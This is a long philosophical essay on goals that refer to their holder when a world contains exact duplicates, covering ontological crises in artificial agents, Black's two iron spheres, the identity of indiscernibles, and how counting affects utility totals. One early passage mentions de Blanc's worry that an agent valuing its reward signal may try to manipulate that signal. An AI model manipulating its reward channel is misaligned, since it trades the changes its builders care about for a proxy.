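# Symmetric Duplicates and Self-Referring Goals

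## World models, goals and symmetries

Some goals refer to the person who holds them. A man who wants to be rich wants money for himself, and a stranger getting rich does not satisfy that goal. Such goals ("keep me alive", "more resources for my family", "look after this child") seldom cause confusion in ordinary life, because only one person could be "me" and only one child could be "this child". Work in philosophy and the theory of agents examines what happens to these goals when the world contains a perfect copy of the person.

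Suppose the man learns that he has an exact twin on the far side of the universe. The twin has the same face, debts and memories of a childhood on a planet just like this one, and he thinks "I want to be rich" whenever the man does. Everything around the man, however far away, has an exact match around the twin. Before learning this, the man could have stated his wish by describing who should get the money, such as the man with a certain name, born in a certain town, who owes his brother four hundred pounds. Now every such description fits both men. He is still sure that he wants the money for himself, but he can no longer state his wish as a general description of the universe that would be satisfied by his own wealth but not by his twin's.

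### How an agent can lose a goal by learning something

An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, whether a person or a program. It has a world model, a description of how the world can be, how it changes and what the agent would observe. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the man, the simplest such function gives 1 to every outcome in which he is rich and 0 to all others.

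The rule's inputs are outcomes in the world model, so a change of model can leave the rule without any inputs. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. He imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. A programmer can specify that goal easily, since temperature depends on the movement of atoms and the classical model contains atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may not refer to atoms at all. The agent would still have its old rule for scoring arrangements of atoms, but its model would contain no such arrangements. It could not plan until it had a goal translation, which is a restatement of its old goal in the terms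 of the new model.

De Blanc considers ways to avoid the problem and likes none of them. An agent could keep one world model for ever, but then it would not be very powerful. It could also define its goal over its own percepts, the stream of things it senses, because the set of possible streams stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way and always tries to maximise the values arriving on its reward channel. De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may try to manipulate.

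The man with the twin has a related problem. Quantum physics left the temperature-keeping agent with no atoms in its model, whereas the news about the twin gives the man two candidates for "me" where he had one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggest why people keep their values through most revolutions in physics. Everything humans value seems to belong to high-level models, the ones with tables and chairs in them, and those survive when the account of the lower levels changes. Demski and Garrabrant would also like to know what happens to values when the high level itself shifts radically. Finding a second copy of oneself is a shift at that level, since it changes the list of persons.

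Some world models hide the problem of identifying which thing in them is the agent. In de Blanc's formal models, the model takes in the agent's action at each step, moves to a new state, and outputs what the agent senses. The agent is whatever is at the other end of these two channels. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a real agent has to appear in its own model as a physical thing, and that a world much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, which would leave it without well-defined input and output channels. When the man raises his right arm, his duplicate raises one too. Defining his goal in terms of his sensations therefore helps him less than it might seem to, because "my sensations" refers to him in the same way that "my money" did.

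### Symmetry on a square, and between two men

Models can differ in their labels and still have the same structure. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of two models that preserves all their structure. For example, the structure of two unlabelled squares, one on paper and one on a wall, might consist only of which corners share a side. An isomorphism then pairs each paper corner with a wall corner so that corners sharing a side on the paper are matched with corners sharing a side on the wall. The first paper corner can go to any of four wall corners, and one of its neighbours can then go to either of two. These two choices determine the rest, so there are eight isomorphisms.

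A symmetry, or automorphism, is an isomorphism from a model to itself. A square has eight: four turns (including the turn through zero degrees) and four reflections. The orbit of an object is the set of all objects that symmetries can carry it to. Any corner of the square can be turned onto any other, so the four corners form a single orbit, and any description in terms of corners and sides alone that fits one corner fits them all. Pairs of corners fall into two orbits, the four pairs that share a side and the two pairs that are diagonally opposite, and these two kinds of pair can be told apart by structure alone.

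If one corner of the square is painted red and colour counts as part of the structure, the only remaining symmetries are the one that leaves everything in place and the reflection across the diagonal through the red corner. The red corner and the opposite corner are each alone in their orbits. The red corner's two neighbours still share an orbit, so no description in terms of the structure distinguishes them.

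These symmetries make goal translation ambiguous. Suppose someone wants to put a coin on one particular corner of the plain paper square and has to translate that goal to the plain wall square. For each wall corner, two of the eight isomorphisms send the chosen corner there. All eight translate the paper square perfectly into the wall square, but they don't all put the coin on the same corner. De Blanc wants a translation to depend on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled their states, and here the structure doesn't single out any corner. If each square had one red corner and the goal were about that corner, every isomorphism would put the coin in the same place.

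The twins behave like the plain square. In the smallest model that works, each man is either rich or poor, which gives four states. We label the men A and B only for bookkeeping. Exchanging them acts on the states as follows.

| State | State after the exchange | Number of rich men | Is A rich? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both poor | Both poor | 0 | No |
| Only A rich | Only B rich | 1 | Yes |
| Only B rich | Only A rich | 1 | No |
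| Both rich | Both rich | 2 | Yes |

Exchanging the twins is a symmetry as long as the model treats them alike, meaning that whatever can happen to one can happen to the other with the same probability. The four states then fall into three orbits, one of which contains the states in the two middle rows. The number of rich twins is the same throughout an orbit, so a goal about that number has a clear meaning whichever twin is called A. But the goal "A is rich" assigns 1 to one of the middle states and 0 to the other, even though a symmetry maps each to the other.

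A symmetric model can therefore contain asymmetric states, and those are the states that matter. If the twins' lives always matched, the man would be rich exactly when his twin was, and he would never have to settle whose wealth he wanted. But chance could make their lives diverge. Adams (1979), in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, describes a starker divergence. He takes a universe imagined by the philosopher Max Black, which contains only two perfectly similar globes, names the globes Castor and Pollux, and puts a person on each. Castor ceases to exist in one possible future, and Pollux does in another. The two futures have the same general features, but for the person on Castor, Adams says, the difference is between being annihilated and somebody else being annihilated instead. He concludes that the difference is real. On Adams's reading, Leibniz held that all facts are ultimately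 general, and someone who agrees with Leibniz will count the two futures as one. The man who wants to be rich appears to side with Adams, at least when he is thinking about his own wealth.

### Wants about the world, about others and about oneself

More precisely, a general feature is a qualitative property, one that a speaker can state without naming or pointing at any particular thing. To use Adams's example, "She owns a house" attributes a qualitative property, but "She owns the house at 1011 Rose Avenue, Ann Arbor" does not, because it involves that particular house. Relations can also be qualitative, such as owning some house or other. Things are indiscernible if they share all their qualitative properties, including their qualitative relations to other things. If a world model is complete, its symmetries preserve everything qualitative, so twins whom a symmetry can exchange are indiscernible.

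Self-referring goals rely on a different kind of word, indexicals such as "I", "this" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the example "I am hungry", with which John says that John is hungry and Mary says that Mary is. It also lists "my" as an indexical. The man and his twin use "my" with the same linguistic meaning but, one would ordinarily suppose, refer to different people.

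Philosophers sort beliefs and desires in a similar way. A de dicto attitude is a belief or desire that the world be a certain way, as when Sally wants somebody in the village to win the lottery. A de re attitude concerns a particular thing, as when Sally wants Bill to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* gives the example of Ralph, who may believe merely that there are spies, or may believe of a particular person that he is a spy. According to the same entry, philosophers have drawn the distinction in several ways. On a common understanding, Sally can have a de re belief about her brother without knowing that it concerns him. For instance, she might see a man laughing across the room and judge that he is happy, without recognising him as her brother.

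A de se attitude is a belief or desire about oneself as oneself, such as Sally's desire to win the lottery. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), gave wanting to be "healthy, wealthy, and wise" as a typical desire of this kind, and the man's want is another. Many philosophers think such a desire is not just a de re desire that happens to concern the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells a story by John Perry that shows why. Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that shopper was Perry, but he stopped to deal with the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess."

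Turner, in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes the contrast as one between content that depicts the world as viewed from nowhere and content that depicts it as the subject views it. A typical world model is a view from nowhere. Lewis compares knowledge of that kind to a portable map with no dot for the "location of this map", and he insists that such a map is incomplete but not at all misleading. In an ordinary world, the man can place the dot himself by looking around and finding the one spot on the map that matches what he sees. In the twin world two spots match, and adding detail to the map does not help, because each new detail appears at both.

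### Exact duplicates and near misses

Most twins do not raise the difficulty in this pure form. Adams describes two men whose lives match except for one night when they are 27. That night, each has a nightmare in which a dragon chases him, but the first man's dragon has ten horns and the second man's has seven. "The one who dreamt of ten horns" fits only the first man, so no symmetry of an accurate world model exchanges them. The same is far more obviously true of human identical twins.

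In a subtler case, the men match atom for atom, including their dreams, but their surroundings differ. Suppose a comet too faint for either man to see is above only one of the planets. The world around the men is then no longer symmetric, and "the man on the planet with the comet" describes only one of them. Similarly, on the painted square, the corner opposite the red one and a corner next to the red one are both plain right angles, and they differ only in their position relative to the paint.

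A translator could use the comet to tell the two men apart, but it is doubtful how much that helps the man himself. He has never seen it. To write it into his goal, he would first have to know that he is the one underneath it, and his twin has the same evidence. It is also odd for the goal's beneficiary to depend on such a minor detail. If the comet drifted off and the two halves of the universe matched again, a goal that had picked out one beneficiary would no longer do so, though nothing in either man's life had changed.

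Symmetry of a whole world is a demanding condition. Adams describes universes that would meet it. Some are symmetrical about a central point, line or plane throughout their history, and others repeat forever in every direction like wallpaper. He allows that they may contain language users, but grants that nobody has reason to believe any actual things are indiscernible. A world model can be symmetric more easily because it leaves things out. A model that omits the comet is symmetric even though the world is not, and an agent can face the perfectly balanced case whenever the facts that separate it from its copy lie outside its model.

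In the balanced case, the man and his twin express the same goal in the same words, and no qualitative description distinguishes them. It is then unclear what makes the man's word "mine" refer to his own money rather than his twin's. It is just as unclear what someone who adopts his goal should do if they have only a complete model of the universe that doesn't mark which man is him. They must decide whether the state in which only A is rich ranks above the state in which only B is rich and, if the two rank equally, how much either is worth compared with the state in which both are rich.

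## Black's two spheres and the identity of indiscernibles

The man's difficulty with his twin depends on the assumption that two things can be alike in every qualitative respect, which some philosophers reject. The identity of indiscernibles, which Leibniz made central to his philosophy, is the principle that no two things share all their properties. If it holds for qualitative properties, a universe with perfectly matched twins is impossible. Every person would have some combination of qualitative properties that nobody else in the same universe had, and one could in principle restate anyone's wish for himself as a wish about whoever fits that combination. The person himself might not be able to do this. As Adams explains, Leibniz thought that the complete concept of an individual was infinitely complex, so that only God could grasp it distinctly.

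### Which properties count

The principle is trivial if every property counts. Any thing *a* has the property of being identical with *a*, and nothing else has that property, so no two things share all their properties. Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (2025), does not accept this as a version of the principle. Things that differ only in being identical with *a* differ in which things they are, but the principle is supposed to require a difference in how they are.

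The usual remedy is to count only qualitative properties, including qualitative relations. A stricter version counts only intrinsic qualitative properties, roughly those a thing has regardless of how it relates to anything outside itself. On that version, any two things must differ intrinsically, not just in their surroundings.

The strict version is easier to doubt. Two Pepsi cans from the same machine seem to match in themselves, although one may have an atom more than the other. Leibniz made the same kind of reply about leaves and drops of water. The two men who match atom for atom, with a comet above only one of their planets, would refute the strict version if such men are possible. They would not refute the version that counts relations, because only one of them lives under a comet, but perfect twins, who also match in their relations, would refute both versions.

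Leibniz defended the strict version in his letters to the English philosopher Samuel Clarke. He argued that if two things matched in themselves, God could have swapped their places without making the world better or worse. God would then have had no reason to prefer either arrangement, and since God never acts without a reason, he did not make such things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this assumes a god whose only reason for creating one world rather than another is that it contains more value. That assumption matters, because the man with the twin prefers one of two arrangements that differ only in which man is rich, and a god who was fond of one twin in particular might have a similar reason.

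### Two iron spheres

The most influential argument against the qualitative version comes from Black's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952), a dialogue between a defender and a critic of the principle. The defender first appeals to the property of being identical with *a*. The critic replies that "*a* is identical with *a*" gives no information about *a*, and that a principle based on such properties amounts to the truism that different things are different.

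The defender then argues that we can discover that there are two things only by finding a quality or relation that one has and the other lacks. If two things matched in everything, no test could show that there were two, and he thinks a claim that no test could support is meaningless. If such claims were meaningful, he says, a man might have nine extra hands, all indistinguishable from his left one, and nobody could ever know.

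The critic describes a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron. Each is a mile in diameter, they are two miles apart, and they have the same temperature, colour and so on. Every quality of one is also a quality of the other, and the same is true of every relation he can think of. If this universe is logically possible, two things can share all their properties.

The defender tries to distinguish the spheres by asking the critic to consider one of them, *a*. The critic asks which one. The defender finds this silly, since a sensible person told to "Take any book off the shelf" would not ask "Which?" But people take a book off a shelf by reaching for it, and nobody is in the spheres' universe to reach. The critic grants that a visitor could arrive, see one sphere on his left and call it *a*, but that would be a different universe, with a visitor in it. Nor can the defender let *a*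 be whichever sphere a visitor would mark first. The critic compares this to talking about the first daisy on his lawn that a child would pick if a child came along, which does not distinguish any daisy now.

So the defender asks him just to think of one sphere, no matter which. The critic refuses this too. He says that to name a spider in his garden, a person has to catch one or describe one uniquely, and "you can't pick one out, let alone 'name' it, by just thinking." He likens the defender to mathematicians who thought the axiom of choice would let them actually select a member from each of many collections without any criterion, when it asserts only that such a selection exists. This is the most important exchange in the dialogue for goals, because a person who wants something for one sphere in particular has to have that sphere in mind, and if the critic is right, they can't do that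 by thinking alone.

Unable to use names, the defender tries to tell the spheres apart by their spatial relations. Each sphere is at some distance from the other but at no distance from itself. The critic agrees but points out that this is true of both, since each is two miles from a sphere and in the same place as itself. The defender then says that they occupy different places. But in this universe, the only reason to call the places different is that different things are in them, so one would have to tell the spheres apart before telling the places apart.

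Coordinates do not help distinguish the spheres either, as Muller (2015) argues in *The Rise of Relationals* while defending the principle. One can choose axes that put one sphere at the origin, (0, 0, 0), and the other two miles along an axis. Only one sphere then has the property of being at the origin, but that property depends on where someone chose to put the origin. If both spheres slide two miles back along the axis, the spatial structure is unchanged and the other sphere is at the origin.

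In his last and best attempt of this kind, the defender supposes that a traveller has visited the spheres and named them Castor and Pollux, the names Adams also used. Being two miles from Castor, he argues, is then surely a different property from being two miles from Pollux. The critic rashly denies this, and the defender points out that plenty of bodies could be two miles from Castor without being two miles from Pollux. The critic then objects that the names are only *a* and *b* in disguise, and that nobody can speak of a property of being two miles from Castor in a universe no traveller has visited.

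Adams remarks that Black does not explicitly separate qualitative relational properties from non-qualitative ones. This distinction settles the exchange. Being two miles from Castor is not a qualitative property, because it involves a particular thing. The defender of the principle may be right that Pollux has this property and Castor lacks it, whether or not anyone has named them, and he can keep a weaker version that allows such properties. But he still cannot defend the qualitative version, because Castor and Pollux match in everything one can state in general terms.

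### Napoleon twice

The defender next doubts whether anyone can speak of distance in a universe without a ruler. The critic answers that he never needed the universe to be empty. He needed it to be symmetrical, and he can have as many things in it as he likes provided that they come in pairs. He imagines a plane running through all of space, with an exact duplicate of everything at an equal distance on the other side. The battle of Waterloo then happens twice, and two Napoleons surrender. Whenever a man marries, his twin marries the twin of his fiancée. (The defender thinks that the inhabitants would do better to believe in one Napoleon and an oddly shaped space, which raises the separate question of whether the number of things in such a universe is a settled fact.)

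The defender finds a flaw in the example. A reflection exchanges left and right, so if one Napoleon has his heart on the left, the one across the plane has his on the right, and the two men are not exact duplicates. Spheres would avoid this problem, because a sphere looks the same in a mirror. The critic therefore replaces the plane with a central point. Every event now has a duplicate at an equal distance on the opposite side of the centre, and the centre itself is inaccessible, so no body has to pass through it. In this universe, he says, twins must be both right-handed or both left-handed.

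That is not correct in three dimensions. Moving every point straight through a centre to the opposite side reverses north and south, east and west, and up and down. Suppose one Napoleon stands upright facing north, with his heart on his left, towards the west. His duplicate is upside down and faces south, with his heart towards the east. The duplicate's left side is to the west, so his heart is on his right, and the flaw has returned.

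A half turn about a vertical line does what Black wanted. It reverses north and south, and east and west, but not up and down. The second Napoleon stands upright, facing south, with his heart towards the east, which is his left. The whole line, not just one point, has to be out of reach, but Black's conclusion about inhabited worlds still holds.

The defender returns to verifiability, arguing that nobody could verify any difference between a universe in which everything has a twin and a corresponding universe without the duplication. The critic, who had put off answering this, replies that a person can verify that there are two things without finding a property that only one of them has. Two similar magnetic poles placed very close together produce a characteristic field, from which an observer can tell that there are two poles even if he can't examine them separately. He might also detect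 two exactly similar stars at a great distance by their combined gravity or the interference of their light. In each case he verifies a fact about the whole arrangement. The defender objects that if he flew up to the stars, one would be on his left and the other on his right. The critic agrees, but says that his arrival would change the universe, and that neither star is on the left before then.

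The magnets refute the claim that one can count things only by telling them apart, but they give less support to the doubled world. An observer can count the poles because their fields combine where he can measure them. The two Napoleons may be too far apart for either to affect anything near the other, in which case no inhabitant could check that there were two. The second Napoleon would then be unknowable, but only someone who thinks untestable claims are meaningless would conclude that he is impossible.

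### Adams's argument from near twins

Black's dialogue ends without agreement. The defender complains that the critic assumed from the start that there were two spheres exactly alike. The critic says that he was only describing a possibility, and that it was up to the defender to find a contradiction in it.

Adams tries to support the possibility by starting from a case that nobody disputes. There could certainly be two iron globes one of which contained a slight chemical impurity that the other lacked, and it would be strange if the absence of the impurity made the universe impossible. He develops the argument most fully with the two men whose nightmares differ in the number of horns on the dragon, ten or seven. Its steps are these:

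1. There could be two men who differ only in this dream and its slight, local effects. Since they differ, they are two men and not one.
2. The dragon with ten horns could have had seven, with both men still existing and nothing else different except the details causally connected with the horns.
3. Men who are distinct in one possible situation are distinct in any other in which they both exist.
4. In the situation with two seven-horned dragons, each man is someone who could have dreamt of ten horns.
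5. In that situation, therefore, two distinct men share all their qualitative properties.

Step 3 follows from the logic of identity. If the men were one and the same in the second situation, that man would be identical with each of the original two, who would then be identical with each other. The argument needs step 4 because "someone who could have dreamt of ten horns" is itself a qualitative description, and if it fitted only one of the men, they would still be discernible.

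To support step 4, Adams assumes that there is another possibility in which the men's dreams are swapped and everything else is the same. Haecceitism is the view that there can be distinct possibilities like these, which differ only in which individual plays which role. The states "only A is rich" and "only B is rich" also differ only in this way, so a reader who thinks they are one possibility described in two ways may well reject Adams's assumption.

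He supports steps 2 and 4 with a remark about time. When the men are 22, nothing has yet happened to distinguish them, but they are already two people, so their being two cannot depend on a dream that neither will have for another five years. Which man is which is also already settled, so either could go on to have either dream. This requires that the universe is not completely deterministic, since two lives that have matched in every way so far must be able to diverge.

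Critics have concentrated on the move from near twins to perfect ones. Such moves are not always valid. For example, two points can be as close together as one likes but cannot be at zero distance from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a dilemma for Adams, in which either this move lacks adequate support or the argument does not need near twins. His own remark about time illustrates the second possibility, since it would work just as well for two men whose lives matched until 22 and then had nothing in common. But the dilemma does not undermine the thought that the number of people alive today cannot depend on what they will dream in five years. Anyone who accepts that thought has a reason to believe in indiscernible people that does not rest on imagining them.

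### Knowing that there are two

Other philosophers accept Black's universe but deny that its spheres are indiscernible. They draw on W. V. Quine, who distinguished three kinds of discernibility. Two things are absolutely discernible if one has a property that the other lacks. They are relatively discernible if some relation holds between them in one direction only, as "later than" does between two chimes in an endless series of identical chimes. They are weakly discernible if each bears some relation to the other that neither bears to itself. Formally, a relation *R* weakly discerns *a* and *b* if and only if *Rab* and *Rba* hold and neither *Raa* nor *Rbb* does (Sheng 2022).

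Being two miles from something is a relation of this kind. Castor is two miles from Pollux and Pollux is two miles from Castor, but neither is two miles from itself. The philosopher of physics Simon Saunders applied Quine's distinction to particles and to Black's spheres. Muller, who worked with him, concludes that Black's example does not refute the identity of indiscernibles, because the spheres do differ qualitatively, though only by a relation.

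He has to restrict the relations that count, because "is not identical with" weakly discerns any two things and would make the principle trivial again. He also excludes descriptions that rely on names or that break a symmetry of the situation, as "is at the origin" does. The symmetry rule requires a description to stay true when a symmetry exchanges the spheres, so no permitted description can fit only one of them, however many relations one adds.

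The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that the spheres are weakly discernible but denies that this answers Black, who meant to show that two things can share all their qualitative properties. Bas van Fraassen and Isabelle Peschard made a similar complaint about points in space, which Muller discusses. Every point is a metre from some other point and not from itself, so this expresses no difference between one point and another. Muller replies that he never claimed that a property separates them, only that a relation does. The two sides agree on the facts about the spheres, and much of their remaining disagreement is over what "discernible" should cover.

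Another objection, which goes back to Bertrand Russell in 1903, is that the argument is circular, because a relation between two things presupposes that there are two and so cannot be what makes them two. Muller answers that Black already stipulates that there are two spheres, so the open question is whether they also differ qualitatively, and the distance between them shows that they do. This answers the objection if weak discernibility is meant to defend the identity of indiscernibles and not to explain why there are two spheres.

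Someone who only wants to know how many spheres there are can use the distance without circular reasoning. Suppose she learns that some sphere is two miles from a sphere, and that nothing in this universe is two miles from itself. If there were only one sphere, it would be two miles from itself, so there are at least two. Van Fraassen and Peschard note that such a deduction does not require the identity of indiscernibles. It also does not single out either sphere.

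The deduction needs a suitable relation, which some models lack. Sheng reports that Hannes Leitgeb and James Ladyman take examples from graph theory, where a graph is a set of points, some of which may be joined by lines. Two points joined by a line are weakly discernible, since each is joined to the other and not to itself. Without the line, the graph contains no relation that makes them weakly discernible. The four-state model of the rich and poor twins also lacks such a relation when both are poor, so it contains two men only by stipulation.

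Knowing the number of spheres is enough for some goals. Suppose the traveller who named them goes home and asks an engineer, who has a complete qualitative description of the spheres' universe, to build a machine that will heat them. She can write the instruction "heat both spheres" or "heat exactly one", and she can check from a description of the result whether the machine succeeded. But if the traveller wants Castor hot and Pollux cold, she cannot write an instruction that specifies this. Muller holds that the question of which sphere is Castor is not even meaningful, because an answer would have to be a description that fits only one sphere, and there is none. The machine could still fly out and heat the sphere on its left. The engineer would then know that one sphere was hot and the other cold, but no description of the outcome, however detailed, would show her whether the traveller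 had got what he wanted.

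## One sphere or two: descriptions that disagree on the count

The engineer who deduced that there were at least two spheres relied on the premise that nothing in their universe is two miles from itself. Some philosophers reject this premise. If space has an unusual shape, or if a thing can be in two places at once, a single sphere could be two miles from itself. Black's universe could then also be described as containing only one sphere. For someone who cares how much of something exists, the value of that universe could depend on which description they used.

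### A drop that reflects itself

Hacking (1975), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, an article with the same title as Black's dialogue, argues that imagined universes can neither refute the principle nor prove it. He starts by imagining a Kantian and a Leibnizian arguing about Kant's example of two drops of water that are exactly alike. The Kantian describes a universe that contains only the two drops. The Leibnizian says that the correct description has one drop and leaves out nothing except the claim that there are two.

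The Kantian objects that every drop in his universe is ten diameters from a drop, which is false of a universe with a single drop. Hacking grants that this would settle the matter if space were absolute, meaning that places exist whether or not anything is in them. But Leibniz held that space consists only of relations between things. On his view, we have to know how many things there are before we can say what the distances are, so the Kantian can't start from the distance and infer the number of drops.

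The Kantian next supposes that each drop has an image of a drop on its surface, as a pond has an image of the sky. The Leibnizian answers that the one drop reflects itself. The Kantian objects that, by the laws of optics, the image on one drop must come from another. The Leibnizian replies that laws only describe what happens in a universe, and that nobody may assume this universe has the same laws as ours. So the Kantian supposes that our own universe ran until 1860, when everything vanished except two drops, which would surely go on obeying the old laws. If the drops had some connection to the earlier world, say to the eggs that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell ate for breakfast just before the end, they would differ in that connection and so be discernible. If they had no such connection, there is no reason to think the old laws still hold.

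Moving drops give the Leibnizian more trouble. In the Kantian's story, two drops approach each other, touch to form a figure eight, and merge. The Leibnizian has to say that one motionless drop suddenly began to split, like a dividing cell, and then became round again. Hacking thinks this sounds more complicated only because we are used to collisions. But he admits that the Kantian can explain why the event happened when it did, because that is when the two bodies ran into each other, and that the Leibnizian would find the question embarrassing. This seems a better reason to prefer two drops than Hacking allows. Someone who knew how the distance between the drops was shrinking could predict the collision, but a description with one motionless drop gives no basis for predicting the event.

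Hacking also redescribes time. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined four sounds, A, B, C and D, repeating in the same order for ever, with no first or last sound. Hacking's Leibnizian says there are only four sounds and each happens once, because time in that universe is a circle on which D comes before A. For space, the blog post *constituent vs world ontology* (2008) credits Hacking with suggesting that there may be no difference between one iron sphere in a space that curves back on itself and two spheres in ordinary space.

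Suppose space contains one sphere and closes up in one direction, so that a traveller who flies straight that way returns to his starting point after two miles. If he leaves the sphere in that direction, he meets the same sphere every two miles. Now suppose instead that space closes up after four miles and contains two matching spheres, each halfway round from the other. He again meets a sphere every two miles. If everything else matches too, the journey is the same in both spaces.

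Black's own universe is not quite like either of these, because there the traveller would meet one more sphere and then fly on through empty space for ever. To describe it as containing one sphere, we would have to count places opposite each other across a line midway between the spheres as the same place. The space would then have an odd shape, in which a circle round that line would be half the usual length for its radius.

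A traveller who chalks a mark on a sphere and flies two miles will find a mark on either description, as long as the universe stays symmetric. In the two-mile space, he returns to the sphere he marked. In the four-mile space, he reaches the other sphere, which his twin marked at the same moment. The two descriptions agree about everything that happens while the symmetry lasts, but disagree about what would happen if something broke it. For example, a traveller without a twin would find a mark in the two-mile space but not in the four-mile space.

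### A sphere in two places

Some philosophers count one sphere without supposing that space is curved. According to the bundle theory of substance, a thing is just a bundle of universals, which are properties that many things can share, such as roundness. Many bundle theorists think a universal is wholly present wherever something has it. O'Leary-Hawthorne (1995), in *The Bundle Theory of Substance and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, argued that Black's example therefore does not defeat the theory. If roundness can be in two places at once, so can a whole bundle of universals, and Black's universe may contain one sphere that is at a distance from itself.

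Dean Zimmerman objected that the spheres could have differed. One might have been slightly hotter than the other, for example, but a single sphere can't be hotter than itself. *Bundle Theory and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, a dialogue, gives the bundle theorist a reply based on Lewis's counterpart theory. On that theory, a thing could have been a certain way if its counterpart, something sufficiently like it in another possible world, is that way. The single sphere can have two counterparts in a world where their temperatures differ, and saying that it could have been two spheres means only that it has two such counterparts.

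*Back to Black* (Calosi and Varzi 2014) continues Black's dialogue with a defender who now believes that one sphere can be in two places. The critic objects that if indiscernible things are really one thing in several places, a leaf of gold and a golden mountain could each consist of a single gold molecule, and they would seem to contain the same amount of gold. The defender replies that an amount can be measured in two ways. The leaf and the mountain contain the same number of molecules, but the gold in the mountain is present in more places.

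The critic then compares two simplified worlds. One contains a single particle of each of seven types, each in one place. The other contains the same seven particles, each in a great many places. The defender says that the worlds differ because particles in the second are at a distance from themselves. The critic answers that the neutral way to state this fact is that a particle of some type is at a distance from a particle of that type, which would be equally true if there were many matching particles. If this fact is enough to distinguish the two worlds, it also distinguishes a universe in which everything has a twin from one without the twins, and in Black's dialogue the defender had denied any verifiable difference between those. If it is not enough, the worlds are the same, and so a sphere in two places is the same as an ordinary sphere in one place. The defender accepts that the worlds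 are the same, and the critic concludes that the idea of a sphere in two places adds nothing to a flat denial that there can be two indiscernible spheres.

This is a problem for a defender who thinks that all real differences must be verifiable in that way. A bundle theorist can reject this requirement, accept that the doubled universe differs from the undoubled one, and still hold that the doubled one contains a single sphere at a distance from itself. But she then has to explain why the sphere is at a distance from itself rather than from another sphere just like it, since the neutral facts fit both descriptions.

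The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the principle describes a further reply, which it traces to Katherine Hawley, in which the universe contains one scattered object that fills both spherical regions. That object is not a sphere and has no spheres as parts, so on this description the number of spheres is zero.

### Why not twenty?

The count could also be higher. If two spheres can match in everything and still be two, with nothing to explain why, it is hard to see why there should not be twenty, with ten overlapping exactly in each place. Michael Della Rocca uses this kind of question to defend the identity of indiscernibles, and *An Explanation of Complete Colocation of Indiscernibles* (Garrett 2023) explains his argument. On a common view, people who deny the principle have to accept that several things could overlap completely. Della Rocca thinks this is absurd because nothing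 would explain why the overlapping things are distinct. But nothing explains why Black's spheres are distinct either, so someone who just asserts that there are two has begged the question.

The argument depends on the demand that every case of distinctness must have an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this requires a strong version of the principle of sufficient reason, on which everything has an explanation, and that Della Rocca recognises that not everyone will accept it. In *The Identity of Indiscernibles and the Articulability of Concepts*, he defended the demand against the critic Robin Jeshion as a natural one to make of concepts such as "object" and "region of space". Garrett argues instead that overlap no longer seems absurd once one distinguishes the ways things can share a place.

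Della Rocca's opponent can also accept two spheres and reject twenty. Spheres two miles apart stand in a relation that neither has to itself, as Muller pointed out, but spheres that overlap completely do not. The opponent can say that things are distinct only if they stand in a relation of this kind. But Hacking's Leibnizian would ask again how the opponent knows that a sphere can't be two miles from itself.

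### What could settle the count

Muller thinks the description of a case should state how many things are in it. If it doesn't, the case is underdescribed and the inquiry has to stop. Black wrote that there were two spheres, so by this rule there are two. This is a fair rule for reading thought experiments, but it doesn't help someone who has a symmetric model of her own universe and wants to know how many things the model represents.

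Hacking's answer varies with the example. He considers P. F. Strawson's imagined universe, which contains only a chessboard whose squares "perceive" each other. We could instead describe it as half a board with a mirror along the diagonal, or as a quarter of a board whose squares observe themselves, if we adjust the laws of perception to match. Hacking calls the choice "entirely a matter of taste". He leans towards the whole board but sees little reason for it, and he denies that it is better for being richer, because repeating the same thing does not add variety. In *constituent vs world ontology*, the blogger goes further and suggests that a fundamental description of the world shouldn't count objects at all.

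The choice between one sphere and two is plausibly a convention when the descriptions agree about everything that happens and everything that would happen. The chessboard universe has no laws except those we write into the description. But if laws determine what would happen to one sphere when a visitor chalked the other, the descriptions make different claims and at most one is right. Simplicity matters in intermediate cases, where one description needs a fold in space or a drop that splits for no reason. Hacking would add that we judge simplicity by the physics we know.

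### Totals, averages and "at least one"

To see how the count affects a goal, suppose each sphere in Black's universe contains *x* units of a valued substance, such as gold.

| Goal | Two spheres | One sphere |
|---|---|---|
| As much gold as possible in total | 2*x* | *x* |
| As much gold as possible per sphere, on average | *x* | *x* |
| At least one sphere that holds *x* units | Achieved | Achieved |

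Only the total changes, and this need not affect any decision. If every outcome a person can bring about is doubled in the same way, all her totals are twice as large on one description as on the other, but this doesn't change how she ranks the outcomes or which gambles she would accept.

The count matters when only some of the outcomes are doubled. Suppose that *x* is 10 and that the alternative is a universe that everyone agrees has one sphere, holding 15 units. Someone who wants as much gold as possible should prefer Black's universe if it contains 20 units and the alternative if it contains 10. Someone who believes Black's universe has one sphere in two places can still get 20 by measuring how widely present the gold is, as Calosi and Varzi's defender does, and would then choose as if there were two spheres. People who agree about the metaphysics can therefore reach different totals,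 depending on what they add up.

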